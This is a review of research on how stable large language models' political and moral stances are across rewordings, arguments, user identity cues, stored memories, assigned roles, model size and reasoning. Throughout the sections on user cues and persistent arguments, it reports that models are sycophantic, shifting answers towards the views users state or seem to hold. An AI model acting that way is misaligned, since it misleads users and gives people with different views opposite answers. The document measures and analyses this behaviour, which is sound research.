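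An argument's relevance seems to affect whether it changes a model's answer. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests how models answer political, historical and religious questions when given arguments for one side. Models adopted the promoted view less often when these were replaced with arguments meant for a different question, so the effect came mostly from what the arguments said. Giving more arguments did not consistently make a model more likely to change its answer.

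Suttle and Lillis found that the quality of the arguments matters too. The strongest writer of legal arguments beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged. Writers were assigned to parties at random, so the strongest would have won about half the time if the arguments had made no difference. These cases have no correct verdict, so the results can't show how much influence a good argument should have.

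*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) finds that models agree more with political and moral claims after a supporting argument and disagree more after an opposing one, both within a single prompt and over several turns. Some answers changed sides, including those on punishment and civil obedience. We would expect this shift both from a model that weighs evidence and from one that goes along with whatever it last read.

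*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested how firmly 12 models hold their stances on each of 19 economic propositions from the Political Compass. Each model received each proposition in three versions: alone, with a supporting argument and with a counter-argument. The models wrote free-text replies at temperature zero, and a program classified each reply as agreement or disagreement. A stance counted as stable if it stayed the same across all three versions.

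About half the stances were unstable, with a share of 52% for left-leaning models and 42% for right-leaning ones. The researchers had created the right-leaning models by giving left-leaning models extra training on right-wing preferences. A model's overall lean did not reliably predict its stance on a particular topic, since left-leaning models took a right-wing stance on 27.6% of topics.

Three features of the test may have exaggerated the instability. The counter-argument prompt both negated the proposition and added an argument, so a model that tends to agree with any statement would appear to have been persuaded. The arguments were rhetorical questions designed to compel agreement, so they applied pressure as well as providing information. The classifier also had no neutral category, so a small change in a hedged reply, such as one that began by calling protectionism a controversial topic,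 could count as a change of side.

Kabir and colleagues also linked this instability to random variation between replies. They sampled 20 replies to each proposition, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the replies spread across the groups. In random pairs of one unstable and one stable stance, the unstable one had the greater spread up to 78% of the time (50% would mean no relationship). Repeating a question without any argument can therefore help predict which stances an argument will overturn. Stable stances were also harder to change through training. When the researchers trained models to lean right, about 58% of unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones, while stable left-wing stances did so much less often.

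### Fifteen questions on one topic

Changes of stance are harder to interpret in longer conversations because these combine new arguments, new questions and the model's own earlier answers. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, ran 1,180 conversations of 15 questions each, on topics such as economic inequality, education policy and vaccines. Three models answered using web pages retrieved for each question. GPT-4o labelled the stance of each answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

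At temperature zero, the label changed an average of 1.9 times per conversation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4 times for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.2 times for GPT-4o-mini. A conversation allows 14 changes, so these averages are 13%, 38% and 65% of the maximum. At temperature 1, the averages were almost the same (1.8, 5.6 and 9.2), so random word choice explains very little of the result. The models were responding to the changing questions, the retrieved pages or the conversation so far.

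These figures include more than reversals of stance. A move from "supportive" to "balanced" also counts as a change. The labelling instructions define a supportive answer as one that agrees with the question's premise, so a model that consistently favours a wealth tax would be labelled "supportive" when a question assumes that the tax works and "critical" when the next assumes that it fails. The researchers also designed 30 to 40% of the questions to ask for opposing evidence, criticism of methods, hypothetical scenarios or trade-offs, and a model that lists the evidence against a policy on request has not necessarily turned against it.

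The study's main measure, the Chameleon Score, is even harder to interpret. It combines how often a model's stance changes, how confident its answers seem when that happens, and how often it reuses sources. Under this formula, a model that never changed its stance but always cited the same pages would score 0.58, higher than the average for any of the three models. Ratnakar and Raghavendra argue that relying on few sources makes models follow the wording of a question, citing a correlation of 0.43 between source reuse and stance changes. With only three models, that correlation may reflect other differences between them.

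The study also does not measure the effect of order, since every model received the questions in the same sequence. Repeating the opening question at the end of each conversation would have given a clearer test of whether a model had changed sides. Shuffling the questions in between would have shown how much of any change depended on their order.

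## How cues about the user and the assigned role change the answer

Prompts often contain clues about the user, such as a party they name or a job they describe, and a chatbot's memory may add details from earlier conversations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the views a user states or seems to hold. This shift is a form of prompt variance because it follows a change in the prompt and has a predictable direction. A sycophantic model can answer each user consistently and still give two users opposite answers.

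Other conservatives often answer the questions that self-described conservatives post online, so a model trained to predict text may give conservative answers a higher probability when a user identifies as conservative. Later training probably strengthens this effect because, as Timoneda explains, the human raters whose rankings guide it tend to prefer agreeable answers.

### Changing only who asks

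Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept political questions fixed and varied only the asker's identity. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first answered 1,643 questions from the Political Compass Test and two Pew sources, with no information about the asker. The researchers then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions. Five opened with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and the sixth had no introduction. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

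The main results concern the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. For each question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to check whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the ordered options to turn one distribution into the other. On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

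| Asker | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Model named the Democrat-coded option as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

With the conservative cue, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive cue raised the share by 10 to 17 points. The average shift in Wasserstein distance was 0.081 for the conservative cue and 0.010, about one eighth as much, for the progressive cue. On the Political Compass, the conservative cue moved all six models to the right, and all but GPT-4o crossed the midpoint.

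In a separate test, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unidentified asker, and 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They infer that a standard audit is not neutral, because models partly adapt their answers to a researcher who seems to expect left-leaning ones. On this account, telling the model that the asker is progressive adds little information, while telling it that the asker is conservative reverses the answer the asker seems to want.

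### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The starting position alone could produce much of the asymmetry. If a model is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. The progressive cue produced between a third and three quarters of the largest shift possible in its direction, and the conservative cue produced about 40 to 80%. By this measure, the two cues were much closer in strength than the eightfold difference suggests.

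Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80). This counts against the idea that models have firm left-wing positions and resist conservative users. But Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that limited room to move right would produce the same pattern. For example, if the conservative cue brought every model to the same place, those that started further left would have moved further.

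The models' guesses about the asker are more direct evidence, though a model that favours an answer may also be more likely to name it as the one the asker wants. Another test suggests that assuming the asker is a researcher explains only a small part of the models' left lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as a student barely changed the answers. Introducing the asker as an "ordinary American" moved them right by 0.035, and as a retiree by 0.032, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If models leaned left mainly to suit a researcher, introducing the asker as a retiree should have changed the answers more, unless models infer that retirees want similar answers.

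A model may also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the models named the Democrat-coded answer as the expected one even when the prompt contained no such phrase.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

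A party label identifies the user's political group, but the model must infer the user's opinion on the issue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of group identity and stated opinion separately. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person opinion that revealed no group, with both, or with neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

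All 13 models moved towards the side they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its shifts for right-wing and left-wing cues.

| Model | Gap from group description | Gap from stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

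The negative figure means that Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that shifted more in response to the user's identity tended to shift less in response to the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76), so a very sycophantic model can appear firm in a test that uses only one kind of cue. With both cues present, models moved by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, whereas the two separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right.

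The prompt's statement that the model was "providing an analysis for a user" with the given background may have encouraged some of this tailoring. The three scoring models agreed less when both cues were present, so the exact sizes of the combined shifts are uncertain.

Other personal details seem to matter much less than stated politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed biographies before neutrally worded survey questions, using 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models with enough data, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. Among the models with downloadable weights, ideology explained 12 to 37% of the variance left after accounting for the other factors, while no other attribute explained more than 2%. The results exclude Gemini 3.1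 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts. It more often failed to answer for conservative users, so identity can also affect whether a user gets a stance.

### What changes over a conversation

Models can guess users' politics even when users don't state a party. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on posts from a debating site and Reddit. When the models were most confident, their accuracy score exceeded 0.8 out of 1. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots act on such guesses. Simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots' agreement, validation and confidence in factual claims shifted with the users' apparent politics.

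Timoneda measured how such cues affect whether a model takes a stance and which one it takes. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their views over several messages and then asked a direct question. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Counting only flips would miss this difference, because most of it is movement between "neither" and a stance.

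A user who argues persistently may have a larger effect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The simulated user supported a claim in one conversation and opposed it in another. A model counted as sycophantic on a topic if its final reply sided with the user both times. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user asked for the model's opinion and 79% when the user argued without asking. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34% to 95%, but Kimi K2's fell from 32% to 24%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed below 8%.

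The study ran each conversation once, so chance could have produced some of these matches. But if verdicts were random, models would oppose the user both times as often as they agreed both times. Most models almost never opposed the user both times, so chance explains little of the high rates. Arguments are a more serious complication, because they give the model information as well as revealing the user's side. Some topics were also settled factual questions, such as whether the Earth is round.

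Some evidence shows models siding more with left-wing users than with right-wing ones. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen and Llama models in nearly 150,000 conversations. In one part, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. Models accepted the left-wing user's argument 13.6 percentage points more often, after adjustment for other differences. They also favoured left-leaning users when two opponents took part in the same conversation.

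This result is compatible with the large rightward shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found, because a model can move a long way towards a conservative user and still accept conservative arguments less often than progressive ones. Elbouanani and colleagues also conveyed each user's politics through the reasons given, so the models may have responded to those reasons more than to the person. The preference also depended on training. Qwen3 8B no longer favoured left-wing users after extra training on articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, but still did after the same training on Wikipedia articles.

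### Memory, profiles and system prompts

Two people who type the same question often send the model different prompts. Many chatbots store facts about a user as short sentences and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations (Pulipaka, Chen et al., *PersistBench*, 2026). The model's answer depends on these sentences as well as the new question, so a remark the user made months ago can change how likely each possible answer is today.

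Suppose a chatbot supports rent control in 80% of runs for a user whose stored memories mention union work, and in 30% for a user whose memories mention renting out flats. Two runs disagree 32% of the time if both are for the first user, and 42% if both are for the second. A run for the first user and a run for the second disagree 62% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the first user would always see support and the second would always see opposition, and neither could discover the difference by asking again.

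Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, built conservative and liberal profiles in ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, using views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked about other subjects in new chats. Answers for the conservative profile mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while those for the liberal profile mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The study is small and qualitative. It also shows that users may have little control over what ChatGPT remembers. Repeating statements of these views ten times added nothing to memory, but a longer discussion of abortion eventually added something.

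Pulipaka and colleagues report a much higher figure, with memories leading to sycophancy on about 97% of test cases for the median of the 18 models tested. This figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was sycophantic. Under that rule, a model whose answers were independent and sycophantic 70% of the time on every case would fail about 97% of cases. Only 40 of the 200 cases concerned ideology, and the questions were meant to have objective answers. Switching the memories off reduced failures substantially, which shows that the memories caused part of the effect.

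Deployers can also assign the model a role through a hidden system prompt. Timoneda cites work by Bućan and colleagues (2026) in which the assigned role affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Fu and colleagues gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing roles and found that the role explained 11 to 25% of the variance in stance, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user's identity or opinion moved the answer. Telling a chatbot to be a centrist may therefore change its initial stance without making it less sycophantic.

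### How an experiment tells such a shift from chance

To isolate the effect of a cue, a researcher keeps the question, model and settings fixed, assigns cues at random and repeats every version of the prompt. Memory must be off unless it is the cue being tested. With only ten runs per cue, the researcher could easily miss a 20-point effect. If support is 60% with a liberal cue and 40% with a conservative one, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points with ten runs per cue and about 10 points with 50.

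Testing opposite cues helps because random sampling has no preferred political direction. A neutral cue is also useful because any extra sentence might change the answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, the share of questions on which each model was closer to Democrats stayed within five points of its original value. The large shift under the conservative cue therefore came from its political content. The equivalent check for memories is to replace a user's stored facts with another person's, which keeps a profile in the prompt but changes its contents.

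Törnberg and Schimmel's main experiment collected only one answer per question and condition, so they ran the three main conditions three more times at a temperature of 1. Most combinations of model, question and cue gave the same answer every time. Even under the conservative cue, where answers varied most, the typical spread between runs was about one fifth of the average shift. The asymmetry also remained in every model under greedy decoding.

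## Which issues and models flip most, and why studies disagree

Models tend to be least consistent on the issues that divide people most. Differences between models are harder to establish, because the same model can look steady in one test and unsteady in another.

### Controversial and settled issues

The broadest comparison of issues dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, over half of them translations, on more than 300 topics. These included controversial topics, such as euthanasia in the United States, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. The researchers measured how much a model's answer probabilities shifted between paraphrases of one question and between different questions on one topic. They also asked 165 people the controversial American questions.

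Chat models, which are trained further after pre-training, were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent between related questions on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Chat models' consistency also varied more across topics than that of base models, which have had only pre-training. On an inconsistency scale with a maximum of 0.46, the chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1 on the same topics. People's consistency also varied by topic, with average inconsistency scores from 0 to 0.44.

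The average divergence across topics was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the Llama 3 chat model, and Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are about as consistent as people or more so. But their method favours the models, because they recorded probabilities for models and actual answers for people. A model whose probability of "yes" moves from 55% to 45% shows very little divergence, while an equally unsure person must pick a side each time and shows the maximum if the answers differ. Related questions can also deserve different answers, since someone may find euthanasia morally acceptable but oppose legalising it.

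A model can lack a consistent position on an issue without changing its answer to any one question. *Beyond prompt brittleness*, also from 2024, sorts statements from voting-advice applications into policy areas and keeps only those on which a model's stance stayed the same under repetition, paraphrasing, negation and reordered labels. On these statements, the larger models mostly favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order. They took no clear side on migration overall because their answers on individual migration policies, though stable, leaned in different directions.

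A newer model also shows large differences between subjects. *Whose Side Are You On?* counts a model's stance on a politician's post as consistent only if it holds across several ways of asking. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported or opposed 44 of 100 posts by Russian opposition politicians but only 21 of 100 by ruling-party politicians. Some of this gap may come from the posts, because a vague post is harder to take a side on.

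### Asking again to predict a flip

Repeating an unchanged prompt can help predict which answers a rewording will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this in March 2026 with everyday moral dilemmas, not political questions. For each model, they correlated how much verdicts varied between runs of the original dilemma with how often edited versions changed the verdict. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 across models. They fell to between 0.23 and 0.49 when the measure of variation excluded the run used as the baseline for flips. These lower figures are safer to rely on, because an unusual verdict in a shared run would raise both measures.

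Even the lower correlations correspond to a large difference in risk. At a normalised entropy of 0.05, which means the runs almost always agreed, the predicted chance that an edit would change the verdict was 15 to 25%. At 0.4, it was 35 to 55%. We would expect this if edits mostly change verdicts that were already close to a tie. Kabir and colleagues saw a similar link on the Political Compass, where the stances that arguments overturned tended to have more varied replies.

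Models' verdicts changed most often when they spread the blame evenly. Edits changed 54.0% of verdicts that initially blamed nobody and 50.6% of those that blamed everyone, compared with 29.8% of those that blamed only the narrator and 8.9% of those that blamed only the other person. Of these changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was at fault, and the rest changed only how the blame was shared. If the same pattern holds for political questions, a balanced answer may be less stable than a one-sided one.

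### No single ranking of models

The same experiment shows why it is hard to name the most stable model. The table gives the share of dilemmas on which three runs of an unchanged prompt did not all reach the same verdict, then the share of verdicts that changed after each alteration. The last two columns come from 100 dilemmas per model.

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Small edits | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
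|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the researchers moved the same instructions into the system prompt, compared with 11% for Claude. With 100 dilemmas, a 28-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who chose GPT-4.1 for its repeatability could therefore get different verdicts after a routine change to the surrounding software.

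Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, which is within the 4 to 13% noise floor, although the two figures measure disagreement differently. The clearest sign that the edits themselves had some effect is in GPT-4.1's results, where small edits changed verdicts at almost twice the model's noise floor.

### Larger models

Larger models are often steadier than smaller ones from the same family. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test ten times each, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the spread of scores for four families. The spread is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations on the two axes. Most of the companies that make these models do not publish model sizes, but "mini", "nano" and "Flash" denote smaller or cheaper versions.

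| Family | Largest version | Middle version | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | mini: 0.63 | nano: 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | mini: 0.25 | nano: 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | 70B: 0.41 | – | 8B: 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro: 1.02 | – | Flash: 0.80 |

Gemini is an exception to the pattern, and its Pro version had the widest spread of all 26 models. Size is also a poor predictor of spread across families. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, had a spread of 0.40, while Qwen3, with 235 billion, had a spread of 0.65. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeatedly gave models a forced choice, Gemma almost never changed sides and Qwen did so more often than any other model, though both have 27 billion parameters.

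*Beyond prompt brittleness* found that reliability rose with size among models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer under all six versions of the instructions for 35.9% of statements, the 13B model for 51.8%, and the 70B model for 74.8%. The larger models still handled negation poorly. Llama 2 70B answered paraphrases as consistently as people did, but it was much less likely than people to reverse its answer when the statement was negated.

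The study's test for repeatability is also weaker than it sounds. It sampled 30 answers per prompt and required clear evidence that the model leaned to one side. A model that supports a statement in 23 of 30 runs passes, even though the answers differ in 37% of all possible pairs of runs.

*Whose Side Are You On?* found no reliable benefit from size, but it compared only small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Agreement across its five list prompts was about 37% for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and 62.0% for one with 8 billion. For Qwen 2.5, it rose from 54.8% at 3 billion to 70.8% at 7 billion, then fell to 54.5% at 14 billion. Leaving out neutral and uncertain answers did not produce a consistent trend either. A study of such a narrow range could easily miss a benefit that appears between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

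Even very large models remain unstable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million answers to personality questionnaires, mostly at temperature zero, while changing the order of the questions. Larger models varied less, but those with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because larger models gave more extreme answers, and a score near the end of a scale has less room to vary. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less consistent.

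### Training after pre-training

Researchers disagree about whether the later stages of training make models more or less consistent, partly because they measure different things. Moore and colleagues found base models generally more consistent than chat models, except that the chat version of Llama 3 was more consistent across paraphrases. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, which sampled long answers instead of reading probabilities, generally found chat models more consistent.

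A base model that splits its probability almost evenly between answers under every wording may look consistent when those probabilities are compared, even though its answers often flip. Base models also rarely answer in the expected form. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, "yes" and "no" were usually not among their ten most probable next tokens. *Beyond prompt brittleness* tried sampling answers from base models but got no reliable ones.

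The results also depend on whether a study counts moves to neutral as inconsistency, as they did for Gemma in *Whose Side Are You On?* In the same study, instruction tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's agreement across prompts from 56.5% to 54.2% when the researchers included neutral and uncertain answers, but raised it from 63.0% to 70.3% when they left those answers out. Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent with instruction tuning by both measures.

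Later training can also reverse a model's lean on particular questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* finds small or moderate effects on most questions, but the bias of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on stay-at-home parenting reversed. Moore and colleagues found chat models so uneven across topics, which could be because training settles some questions firmly and leaves others close to a tie.

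The aim of training matters as well as the amount. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing political prompts alike. The model's scores then varied less across five prompt templates than those of any other model tested, including much more capable ones.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning seems to help most when a question has a right answer. On the commonsense puzzles of *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode had the smallest gap between the share of answers it got right (80.3%) and the share it got consistently right (74.0%). In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), telling models to reason step by step cut how often they conformed to a majority view from 13.3% to 6.7%.

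The evidence that reasoning makes answers more stable is weaker for questions without a right answer. Tosato and colleagues found that answers to personality questions generally varied more with reasoning on, across models from OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. They used a temperature of 0.6 and shuffled the questions, so the variation reflects both random sampling and question order. Debevc and colleagues found the opposite on the Political Compass. Qwen 3's scores varied less across prompts in thinking mode, although the two modes also used different temperatures.

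Most of the open models that Tosato and colleagues tested with reasoning became more certain of each answer even as their answers varied more. This can happen because the model computes its final answer from the reasoning it has just written. Suppose the reasoning favours a wealth tax in 60% of runs and opposes it in 40%, and the final answer follows the reasoning 99% of the time. The model then gives one answer a probability of 99% in every run, yet two runs disagree 48% of the time. Measuring only the final answer's probabilities would therefore miss nearly all of the instability.

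A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning much. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models conflicting information on non-political questions and compared cases where a model reached opposite answers under two conditions. The step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the exception. Its reasoning differed more when its answer changed.

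Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their moral dilemmas and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%, close to the 22 to 28% for ordinary models when the prompt's structure changed. The two groups contained mostly different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Verdicts were less stable when the reasoning included rechecking. When models rechecked a dilemma under all three prompt structures, they gave the same verdict 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. But the models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, which suggests that difficult cases cause both the rechecking and the instability.

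More variation isn't always worse. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models an economics exam in five rounds, with and without a misleading passage. The passage made reasoning models' answers slightly less consistent. Models without a reasoning mode became more consistent because they repeated the same wrong answer more often.

### Does the model matter more, or the prompt?

The share of variance in political scores that a factor explains depends on how much the experimenters varied that factor and everything else. Two studies from 2026 can therefore both be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other. Sakhawat and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the variance to which model they asked and less than 2% to the prompt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues attribute 88 to 93% to the role that the prompt assigned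 and less than 3% to the model.

Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven models with ten versions of an opening line, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". The versions, taken from the earlier study by Röttger and colleagues, differ very little. Bućan and colleagues kept the questions fixed and gave seven models 12 political roles, from moderate to hardline, and a neutral baseline. Each role was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that assigned the model a set of beliefs. They ran each combination ten times, for 63,700 answers in total.

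An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Two models have average economic scores of −2 and 2, and each model's scores have a variance of 0.25 across repeated runs. One experimenter uses two wordings that move every score 0.3 points to the left or right. Another experimenter uses two roles that move every score seven points to the left or right.

| Source of variance | Experiment with wordings | Experiment with roles |
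|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 (92%) | 4 (8%) |
| Wording or role | 0.09 (2%) | 49 (92%) |
| Repeated runs | 0.25 (6%) | 0.25 (under 1%) |
| Total | 4.34 | 53.25 |

The models are four points apart in both experiments, but the share of the variance they account for falls from 92% to 8%. Bućan and colleagues give the same explanation for their disagreement with Sakhawat and colleagues. They also acknowledge that the share for roles is large partly because they chose roles that cover the political spectrum.

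The choice of models also affects the shares of variance. One of the seven models that Sakhawat and colleagues used in the wording experiment was on the economic right, while the other 32 models in the study were all on the left. An outlier like this increases the variance between models, which reduces the share attributed to wording.

Wording can also have a substantial effect on individual models even if its share of the variance is small. Sakhawat and colleagues' figure for the prompt covers only shifts that the models share. If one opening line moves some models left and others right, those shifts cancel out and the analysis counts them as leftover variance, which is about 1.5 to 8% on the axes they report. The leftover also includes random variation, which they can't separate from these shifts because they ran each wording only once per model.

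Bućan and colleagues could measure this kind of interaction because they repeated every combination. Differences in how models responded to particular roles explained 8.4% of the variance on the economic axis and 5.1% on the social axis, three to seven times as much as average differences between models. Without an assigned role, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview, a difference that a political score can hide.

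### How a stable average hides flips

Both studies analysed whole-questionnaire scores, which can remain stable while many individual answers flip. Suppose a questionnaire has 62 items, as the Political Compass does, and each answer counts as +1 for support or −1 for opposition. Suppose also that a model supports each item in 70% of runs and that its answers to different items are independent.

Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so about 26 of the 62 answers differ between two completed questionnaires. The average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A single answer has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and averaging 62 independent answers divides that by 62. The standard deviation of the average score is therefore

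√(0.84/62) ≈ 0.12.

About 95% of runs would score between 0.17 and 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model's score would almost always be positive, even though two runs give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

A comparison between models can hide the flips even more. In a hypothetical group, half of the models behave like this one and the other half support each item in only 30% of runs. The average scores are 0.4 and −0.4, so the variance between models is 0.16, compared with about 0.014 between runs of one model. The choice of model explains 92% of the variance in questionnaire scores. But for single answers, the total variance is 1, and the choice of model explains only 16% of it. A researcher could therefore reasonably call the models' overall politics stable even though a user who asks one question could not rely on the answer.

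Averaging hides less of the run-to-run variation when answers are correlated, as they can be when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average score would rise from 0.12 to 0.31, while the flip rate for each item would stay at 42%.

A score that never changes is stronger evidence of stability, because flips could produce it only if they cancelled out exactly every time. Four of the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, had exactly the same economic score in all ten runs, so they probably gave the same economic answers throughout. GPT-5's spread of 0.32 is harder to interpret, because it could come from changes of side or from changes between "agree" and "strongly agree".

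## Whether unstable answers show that a model has no values

When a model supports a wealth tax in one answer and opposes it in the next, it is tempting to conclude that it has no view on the matter at all. Set out formally, the argument runs:

1. If a model holds a value that settles a question, its stance on that question survives irrelevant changes.
2. On many contested questions, models' stances do not survive irrelevant changes, such as a synonym, a reordered list or a second run.
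3. Models therefore hold no values that settle those questions.

"Value" here means a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others. It does not require feelings or consciousness, which nobody could detect by counting changes of stance. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but only for the questions on which stances changed. Anyone who concludes that models have no values at all must also explain why their stances on other questions are so steady. For example, all nine models that Alali and colleagues tested supported equal rights for women in every wording.

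### People change sides too

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about whether unstable answers show that voters lack opinions. In 1964 Philip Converse analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview would have predicted the third better than the first did. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these questions, only "non-attitudes", and picked an answer more or less at random.

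In the simplest version of this theory, a share s of the public has perfectly stable opinions and everyone else guesses. The proportion taking the same side twice is then s + (1 − s)/2. If that proportion is 0.65, s is 0.3, so 70% of the public is guessing. Converse found that this model fitted one question almost perfectly and the others less well.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people with settled opinions may answer inconsistently because survey questions and answer categories are vague. He estimated how much error this vagueness causes and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to it.

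A few interviews can't easily distinguish these two explanations. If everyone has an opinion but gives the answer that matches it only 77% of the time, two interviews will disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time, the same rate as if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% were guessing. A third interview would barely help, because under either explanation slightly less than half of the public would give the same answer all three times. Twenty interviews per person would distinguish the explanations, because guessers would mostly split their answers about ten to ten, and people with imperfectly expressed opinions about fifteen to five. But people might remember their earlier answers if the interviews were close together, and their opinions might change if the interviews were far apart.

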